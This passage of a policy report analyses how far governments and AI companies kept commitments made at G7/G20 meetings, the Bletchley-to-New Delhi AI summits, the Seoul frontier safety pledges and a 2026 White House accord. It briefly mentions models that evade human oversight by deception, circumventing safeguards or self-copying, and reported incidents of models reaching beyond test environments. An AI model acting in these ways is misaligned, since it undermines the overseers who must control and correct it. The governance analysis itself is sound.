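The most systematic evidence comes from summits of the G7 (seven large advanced economies) and the G20. Their declarations are non-binding, and research groups at the University of Toronto have tracked what members do afterwards. Analysts select commitments from each summit's documents and check how each member acts on them before the next summit. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for inaction or for doing the opposite. They usually convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0 per cent and +1 as 100 per cent. Over the long run, the G7 has scored roughly 75 per cent and the G20 slightly less.

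These figures give half credit for partial compliance, so they shouldn't be read as the share of promises kept. A government that keeps every promise only in part scores 50 per cent. A score of 75 per cent could mean that members kept half their promises fully and the other half partially, or that they kept three quarters fully and ignored the rest.

A summit can produce hundreds of commitments, but analysts can score only those specific enough to check. If the argument about p is right, governments are more likely to keep the specific ones, so the average score probably overstates how well they keep the vague ones. Analysts also rely heavily on public announcements, and a year is often too short to tell whether an announced programme was carried out.

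The biggest limitation is that the scores measure compliance, not effectiveness. Shaffer and Pollack take this distinction from Raustiala: a government complies if its conduct matches the text, but the text is effective only if it caused that conduct. A finance minister who promises a programme that is already in the budget earns +1 without changing anything. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare the promised policies with similar ones those governments left out of the declaration. Even a favourable result might not carry over to a large one-off pledge, because G7 leaders meet the same few colleagues every year and can ask them about last year's promises.

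## What did the AI summit declarations change?

Governments have endorsed at least one text at each of the four AI summits, and the number of endorsements has roughly tripled since the first. Over the same period, the texts lost almost all their content on frontier AI. It is unusually hard to tell whether the declarations changed what governments did or merely matched it, because ministers often announced new programmes the same week they signed, and commentators later credited the declaration with whatever had happened around that time.

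### Bletchley Park, November 2023

British officials wrote the first draft of the Bletchley Declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes a version dated 16 October that the UK had sent to attendees, and reports that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The final version came out on 1 November, the summit's first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, as well as the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later.

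The endorsers see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, which is the final text's strongest statement on risk. The October draft was blunter. The passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote from it use "dangerous" four times. The final text never uses the word, and "the most dangerous capabilities" became "the most significant capabilities". Where the draft described AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", the final text has "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is much harder to picture. It is unclear which governments asked for these changes, but the final text kept the word "catastrophic", and China endorsed it.

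The endorsers promised little action on the risks they recognised. They resolved to keep cooperating, to support a network of scientific research on frontier safety, and to meet again in 2024. They said they would work on subjects including testing tools and public-sector expertise, but no government committed to testing a model. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, still thought the declaration was a solid start. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the outcome as "commonplace platitudes".

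A smaller meeting the next day produced a more concrete document. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the British chair's report on a session that brought together the leaders of ten countries and the EU with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China is not on the list. The governments planned to invest in their own capacity to test frontier models. They also accepted a growing role in making sure outside evaluations take place, and said these should happen before and after release. Because the document is a chair's statement, nobody had to sign it, although the UK describes its plan as agreed.

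Even a well-placed observer confused the two documents. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the commitment on testing before release. None of the four appears in the chair's statement. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank whose staff had advised the UK on the summit. He had also attended the closed session on the last day.

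The UK government, as host, also published a general account, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It records ideas that went well beyond the declaration. Some participants suggested, for example, that developers might have to prove that models above certain capability thresholds are safe before deploying them, and that governments should test models early in training. The chair could include these ideas because the summary did not need the agreement of 28 governments.

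### Where the institutes and the scientific report came from

People usually credit Bletchley with the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, and the international scientific report on AI safety. The dates make it unlikely that the declaration produced either.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | The UK's draft declaration; a paper sent with it proposes an expert panel and a yearly report on the science |
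| 26 October | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces a UK AI Safety Institute and says he will propose the panel at the summit |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1 November | Governments publish the Bletchley Declaration; Vice President Kamala Harris announces a US institute |
| 2 November | The UK issues the chair's statement on testing and names the scientist who will lead the report |

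The British institute predated the declaration by six days. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) presented it as a further step after a government taskforce that already had £100 million. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the British and American decisions to set up institutes had made the agreement on testing possible. In the testing statement, however, the chair calls the institute the UK's contribution to the new collaboration, which could suggest that the agreement came first.

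Harris announced the American institute at the US embassy in London on the day the declaration appeared. Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, describes it as an imitation of the British move the week before. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) ties the measures to Biden's executive order. If anything around the summit influenced the Americans, Sunak's announcement is more likely to have done so than the declaration, which never mentions institutes. Data Center Knowledge's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* reads the declaration's phrase "relevant initiatives" as a reference to the two institutes. If that is right, the drafters were acknowledging decisions that Britain and America had already made.

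The case for crediting the declaration with the scientific report is slightly stronger. In its summary, the UK government says the report builds on the declaration's commitment to a shared, evidence-based understanding of risk. But the UK had proposed the report while the declaration was still a draft, and a British ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, to lead it. The UK did need other governments to nominate members of the advisory panel, and Sunak said on the last day that every country had committed to do so. They could have made that commitment without negotiating a paragraph on catastrophic harm.

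A common cause would explain the timing better. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, treat the institute and the summit as parts of a single British response to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. They also trace the idea of a global summit in London to a House of Lords committee in 2018. If the same worry led ministers to create the institute and hold the summit, the institute would probably have existed without the declaration.

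The summit itself may well have mattered as a deadline. A prime minister about to host other leaders wants something to show them, and a visiting vice president doesn't want to arrive with less. Cuéllar credits the summit with spurring Biden's executive order, a draft code of conduct from the G7 and the appointment of a director for an industry safety body, all in the days before it began. Biden's officials must have been preparing an order of that scope for some time, so the summit probably changed its date at most. A summit that adopted no text would have set the same deadline.

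### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit and co-chaired it with the UK. On 21 May, leaders issued a declaration with an annex on scientific cooperation, and ministers issued a separate statement the next day.

The ten countries and the EU that endorsed the leaders' declaration were the same governments that attended the Bletchley session on testing. In the annex, reproduced by the Australian Government, the leaders acknowledge the chair's statement from that session and say they want to develop an international network to advance the science of AI safety. Such a network of institutes existed by early 2025, when Velasco and colleagues recommended that the summits engage with it regularly.

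This is the best example in the series of action following an agreed text. The leaders named a network that did not yet exist, and their governments then built it. They may have intended to do so anyway, since several were already setting up institutes that would need to work together. The chair's statement also contributed at least as much to the network as the Bletchley Declaration did, because it already set out the governments' plans to share methods and exchange staff.

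Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU endorsed the second text. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The statement is more specific about risk than any other text that governments accepted at the four summits. The ministers recognise that a model could pose severe risks through a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also cite the risk that models could meaningfully help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons.

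The first of these passages restores much of what negotiators had cut from the British draft seven months earlier. China's absence may have made that easier. But India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia accepted the wording, and the interim version of Bengio's report had since appeared, so ministers could rely on a scientific document that did not exist at the time of Bletchley.

The ministers also came closer than anyone else in the series to making a commitment with a deadline. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Capability thresholds had appeared in the British chair's summary from Bletchley, but not in the Bletchley declaration.

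Neither the statement that governments endorsed in Paris nor the one from New Delhi a year later contained thresholds. Officials may have made progress in technical meetings, but the governments never jointly adopted a result. At Seoul the companies had separately promised to present their own risk frameworks in Paris, so in practice each developer decided what counted as too dangerous.

Outsiders would struggle to show that any minister had broken the promise, though. The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". A government that sent one official to one workshop could claim to have complied. The text set a clear deadline but did not specify who would write the proposals or who would receive them.

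### Paris, February 2025

France broadened the summit's agenda. Velasco and colleagues describe separate tracks on topics such as innovation and culture, and the future of work, and warn that a broad agenda could entangle the summit series in general arguments about technology. About 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, endorsed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They praised the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul, but their firmest commitment on risk was to keep addressing AI's threat to reliable information. They did not repeat the earlier language about catastrophic harm or models that evade human control.

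Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the statement, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Free Malaysia Today reports that the United States explained its decision by warning that regulation could hold back innovation. In his speech to the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. A British government spokesperson said the UK agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

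Both governments declined to sign, but for different reasons, which a count of signatures doesn't show. The Americans worried about governments doing too much. The British had founded the series to discuss severe risks and thought the text didn't adequately address one of them, the risk to security. A firmer passage on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would not have answered Vance's complaint.

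### New Delhi, February 2026

India settled the text of its summit declaration early. By mid-January, the European Commission had told EU member states that it intended to begin discussions on a declaration, according to a paper listed in the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). The member states had a revised draft by 10 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Apart from the list of endorsers, the adopted version (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026) differs from that draft only in spelling, punctuation and grammar.

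The one-day delay at the end of the summit was therefore only to gather more signatories. India's IT minister had more than 70 on the Friday and hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The first published count was 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The endorsers include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

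The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not occur in the declaration. The closest it comes to mentioning risk is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". "Voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages. The governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives it lists. DGA Group reports that an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. The Commons had not launched publicly when the firm was writing, shortly after the summit. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the initiatives, which it thought duplicated work at the UN.

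Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Free Malaysia Today. Kak argued that the broad support, and the American signature in particular, showed that the industry approved of the agenda. That is a fair inference about this text, since a government could endorse it without changing anything. The inference doesn't hold generally, because the United States, under a different president, also endorsed the much franker texts at Bletchley and Seoul.

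The American position at the summit supports Kak's reading. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said on Friday that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and the next day the United States was among the declaration's signatories. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. That may be right, but the declaration requires too little of its signatories to test it.

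Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, defended the New Delhi commitments as "not completely inconsequential". He thought it mattered most that governments had made any commitments at all, because they could build binding law on them. The European Union did copy the cyber norm on the public core into law, but that norm precisely described a particular kind of conduct. The New Delhi declaration contains very little on safety that a legislator could copy. Russell's argument applies much better to the Seoul ministerial statement.

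DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) makes a more easily checked complaint, that the endorsers never mentioned the UN's new scientific panel on AI or the Global Dialogue due to meet that July. Adding a sentence to link the two processes would have been easy unless a signatory objected, which is plausible given the US government's hostility to global governance.

### More names, less content

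| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | Firmest wording on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; problems of control |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Developers of frontier AI have a "particular responsibility" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Models that evade human oversight; chemical and biological weapons; a plan to identify thresholds |
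| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | No specific frontier risk |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | No mention of frontier AI |

Of the 28 countries that accepted "catastrophic" in 2023, 26 later agreed to drop such strong language by endorsing the New Delhi text (Nigeria and Türkiye are the exceptions). The table is therefore a weaker fit than it first appears for Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme, in which each new signatory weakens the text.

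The change seems to have come from a few of those governments rather than from the newcomers. The US administration that took office in January 2025 was hostile to international rules. The purpose of the meeting also changed with its host. Britain wanted a statement about the dangers of the technology, whereas India wanted poorer countries to get access to it. India also wanted as many signatures as possible, which gave it a strong reason to start from a draft that nobody would refuse.

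As at the military AI summits, each host started from a new text. At Seoul, leaders and ministers referred back to Bletchley, and the Paris signatories referred to both earlier summits. The New Delhi declaration refers to none of the three, and no government had to explain why it no longer mentioned catastrophic harm.

### How much credit do the texts deserve?

The most favourable assessment is a policy memo by Velasco and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They count the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' commitments, the scientific report and the British and American institutes among the summits' early achievements. They also argue that regular meetings kept governments and companies accountable, and that the attention of heads of government strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. On this view, the summits have been a practical way to influence policy,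 even though they consist mainly of discussion.

The memo was written by people close to the events. It draws on a workshop with organisers of previous summits, who could describe what happened behind closed doors but also had reason to think well of it. Bengio, who leads the scientific report, is a co-author. The main text treats the Paris summit as still to come, so it assesses the two strongest meetings of the series without knowledge of how much of their content the next two would drop, though it warns that political attention might wane and the focus might drift.

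Their case is also more about the summits than the declarations. The memo lists the Bletchley Declaration as one achievement alongside the institutes and the report, and does not argue that it caused them. DFRLab, which is far less impressed by New Delhi, similarly describes earlier summits as meetings that secured practical results, such as the British institute at Bletchley and philanthropic pledges in Paris, and were never set up to produce binding standards. So admirers and critics largely agree that the useful work was separate from the declarations.

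The declarations may have had some smaller effects. In November 2023 China endorsed a sentence about catastrophic harm from AI, which other governments and campaigners can still quote back to it. The Bletchley endorsers also said they would meet again in 2024, and they did, though South Korea and France could have offered to host without the declaration. The UK had wanted a meeting every six months, but the intervals have grown from six months to nine, then twelve, and the gap before the Geneva meeting will be sixteen.

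Later citations are the most direct evidence that a text had any influence, and most traceable ones come from inside the summit series. The British chair cited the declaration to support the scientific report, and the Seoul leaders cited the British chair. Those links matter because the network of institutes grew out of them. A stronger sign would be a budget or law for which officials gave a summit declaration as their reason. The memo cites one case outside the series, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but says that the code built on commitments made at the summits, and companies made by far the most detailed of those.

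The safety institutes have so far outlasted the wording of the declarations. In June 2025, four months after refusing to sign in Paris, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023, updated January 2026). The new name dropped "safety", much as the declarations had, but the centre kept working and has since published technical benchmarks for generative AI.

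## Do companies keep the promises they make at forums?

Most of the companies that promised at the Seoul AI summit to publish a safety framework have done so. Fewer included everything they had promised, and many later revisions weakened the frameworks. It is much harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks, because outsiders seldom see what they do in practice. Whether companies keep their promises matters when a forum decides what kind of text to produce, because a declaration among states doesn't commit developers to anything. At Seoul, only the companies' document included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be sufficiently reduced.

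### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, give examples, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If the company could not keep risks below them, "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

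The text is specific by the standards of AI summits, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It can also withhold sensitive commercial information if it judges that the harm of disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. This last provision applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, so, read literally, it lets a company drop its promise to stop if it explains why.

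### Who published a framework

Four more companies later joined the 16 original signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Around that time, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories in its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though xAI's was only a draft. Ten of the 11 were original signatories.

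The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a civil society group, judged the original sixteen companies more strictly. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

Nvidia published its framework later in 2025, bringing the total to twelve. The total was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) collected every public version in *Silent Revision*. A December 2025 copy of METR's index still listed no framework from 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

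Twelve out of twenty is mediocre, but the timing suggests that the pledge had an effect. METR's first survey of such policies, in August 2024, covered three. About six months later there were eleven, and the new ones came from companies as different as Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Meta. These companies might all have published eventually, but probably not within the same few months without a deadline.

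### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents as they stood in December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. A framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the pledge, because the Seoul text allowed other kinds of thresholds.

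The wording varies just as much. Meta writes that if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated, "we will stop development". xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize". Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are serious harms but mostly not the catastrophic ones that the other frameworks address.

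Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so unachievable criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

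The researchers found phrases such as "may consider" attached to the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measure risk relative to what competitors' models can already do, which could let the whole industry relax its standards. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The benchmark comes from much older industries, such as nuclear power, whose standards the companies did not promise to meet at Seoul, so a low score shows that a framework is weak, not that a company broke its promise.

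### How companies have revised their frameworks

Zhu followed 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions of the frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, 64 per cent of the significant changes could not be identified from the company's own account of the revision. By a lenient standard, which gives credit for vague mentions, the figure was 30 per cent. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings could not be identified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

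These figures need some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, and no second person coded them independently. A change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another counted as a weakening. Even so, the finding bears directly on the companies' promise at Seoul to explain changes in public. Zhu found no explanation for any of xAI's four revisions, which looks like a plain breach that an outsider can document.

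Anthropic openly made the most important change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version without that commitment. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

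The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and their external review, and adds an appendix of commitments that relate to Anthropic's competitors. The company also published a marked-up copy showing every change, as it has for each revision since May 2025. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 of the policy.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. That last view goes too far, because a company can drop one promise and keep others. But Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise would apply to any developer that loses ground by holding back alone. Anthropic's framework also scored highest in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so a good framework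 doesn't guarantee that a company will keep the hardest promise in it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed test of company promises covers an earlier set, which companies negotiated with the Biden White House rather than at a multistakeholder forum. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

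The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
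| Reporting what a model can do | All 16 companies |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average, but many companies make no such models |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% on average; eleven companies scored zero |
| Sharing safety information with government | 2 companies |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | No company |

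Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies seem to have kept their promises best where they had a commercial reason to act anyway. A developer wants customers to know what its model can do, but gains little from inviting outsiders to look for flaws.

These scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose. A company that has excellent security but doesn't disclose it scores zero, and there are sensible reasons not to disclose it. Scores can also be too high. Every company got credit for joining a forum to share information on safety because all of them belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with two charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some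 abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge.

Evidence of what companies did afterwards is rarer and less flattering. At the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. That was less than six months after the summit, so it doesn't show what they did later. Readers need this kind of information, but nobody had agreed to report it, and it came out because a journalist asked.

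### The two pledges of 2026

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI across the economy and to test how well models work in different languages and cultures. Both measures could be useful, especially to countries whose languages developers have neglected. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls them "a pair of safety commitments", but that description is generous because neither deals with severe risks.

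Under the first commitment, companies are to publish the statistics by the next summit, in Switzerland, according to Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They can do so themselves or by contributing data to an international project. Because each company chooses the tools, benchmarks and AI systems for the language tests, as The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* reports, almost any testing would meet that commitment.

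The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, again addressed severe risks. Its signatories were President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign it. Like the 2023 commitments, it is a deal between one government and a few companies.

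The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These are largely the arrangements that Stelling and colleagues had found missing. The companies also promised to prevent models from breaking into computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

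The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date, which is a weaker promise. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

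### How the four pledges compare

| Pledge | Specificity | Deadline | Owner | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Eight commitments, several too vague to test | None; they last until laws cover the same issues | The company | No mechanism |
| Seoul, 2024 | Lists what a framework must contain; companies set the thresholds | Paris summit, for publication | The company, which must assign roles internally | Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but not whether the company follows it |
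| New Delhi, 2026 | Names two tasks; companies choose most of the details | Next summit, for the statistics | The company | Anyone can see whether statistics appear |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Names four layers of control; companies design them | Dates in December 2026 and January 2027, set nine weeks after signing | An internal team and a board committee | An external auditor, who reports to the board |

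The accord is the strongest of the four on ownership and checking, although each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, so every company could meet the December deadline without the public learning anything about its models. By contrast, Seoul's main product is a public document, so outsiders could count, score and compare the results, but nobody has to verify its contents.

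A future pledge could combine the two by having each company publish a short report on what it did, signed by a named executive and checked by an outside auditor. Wang and colleagues recommend something close to the reporting part, a transparency report six months after signing. They also want commitments aimed at particular kinds of company, because the 2023 text included protecting model weights, although most of the firms it covered don't develop models. One encouraging sign from the December meeting is that signatories can add dates to a vague pledge without reopening its text.

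### From pledges to law

Legislators have already taken up the idea of a safety framework. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The first framework came out eight months before companies met in Seoul, but the summit spread the practice to companies that had no framework. That probably made it easier for legislators to treat publishing one as a normal thing to ask of companies.

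In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Seoul text also says it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but it does not require a threshold that the model has not yet reached. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

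California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which addresses the main weakness of a voluntary pledge but may give companies a reason to promise less. The law does not prevent this, because a company that significantly changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu argues that regulators should also require companies to list every changed commitment, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without mentioning what it removed.

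A list of changes is of limited use without the old text. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework and lists the changes made across its four versions, but the first three versions are no longer on the site that hosted them, so readers can't check whether the list is complete.

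## What did the UN decide for its dialogue on AI?

In 2025 UN member states spent about six months arguing over whether a new multistakeholder forum, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, should lead to an agreed text. They settled on a mixture in which the co-chairs write a summary that needs no one's approval, and states alone will look for "common understandings" in 2027. Most of the drafts are public, so readers can trace how the paragraph on outcomes changed.

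### How paragraph 8 changed

The Dialogue comes from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. Members promised a dialogue and a scientific panel but left the design to later talks, which the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led as co-facilitators. In February 2025 the two ambassadors listed only "non-binding outputs" in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, their first full draft, in March, provided only for a summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs.

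Business was content with that. In its comments on the draft, the International Chamber of Commerce wrote that non-binding outcomes would keep the Dialogue from "becoming drawn into negotiations over wording" (ICC, 2025). In May, however, the co-facilitators proposed a text that states would have to agree on. The co-chairs would hold consultations before each New York meeting of the Dialogue on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

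| Version, 2025 | What would come out besides a summary | Who would agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Nothing | Nobody |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A declaration on AI governance | The General Assembly |
| Revision 2, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact | States, during the review |
| Revision 3, 24 June | A separate resolution on AI governance, before the review | The General Assembly |
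| Revision 4, 17 July | A declaration, as an input to the review | States would negotiate it; others could endorse it |
| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings", as an input to the review | States, in consultations |

The June resolution was the strongest of these. It would have been a formal Assembly decision, which a majority can pass over objections, and the UN General Assembly draft required its adoption before the review. The resolution "proved to be a contentious point", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

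Revision 4, the UN General Assembly draft of July, named no body that would adopt the declaration, and so gave up the Assembly's authority and the option of a vote. Instead, the declaration would be "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders". Companies, researchers and campaign groups could have signed it but would have had no part in negotiating it, which was left to governments. Even so, a list of endorsers would have shown whether the developers of frontier AI accepted what states had agreed.

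The final version also dropped the list. The UN General Assembly replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and removed the word "declaration", so states need not produce a document. The job also passed from the diplomats who will run the review of the Compact to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, who will know the discussion better but won't draft the review. Outsiders lost the chance to endorse the result but gained a smaller role, since the co-chairs must take their contributions into account, which Revision 4 did not require.

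The change also spared governments a public tally of who had refused to sign.

### Who pressed for an outcome

The clearest demand for a stronger result came from the developing countries in the Group of 77 and China. At the adoption in August, the Group of 77 (2025) said it had emphasised "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and a strong intergovernmental framework. The bloc had taken a similar position before. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that, during the talks on the Compact, China worked with it to promote state-centred governance and strict sovereignty.

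The timing also fits. In mid-June, when the draft provided only for a chapter in the review, the bloc said it could not support the text, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Revision 3 appeared a week later with the proposed resolution, but it also added a paragraph on helping countries build AI capacity and a topic on open-source models. The bloc's complaint, as Global Partners Digital describes it, was mainly about support for developing countries and the primacy of states, so the resolution may have been only part of what it wanted.

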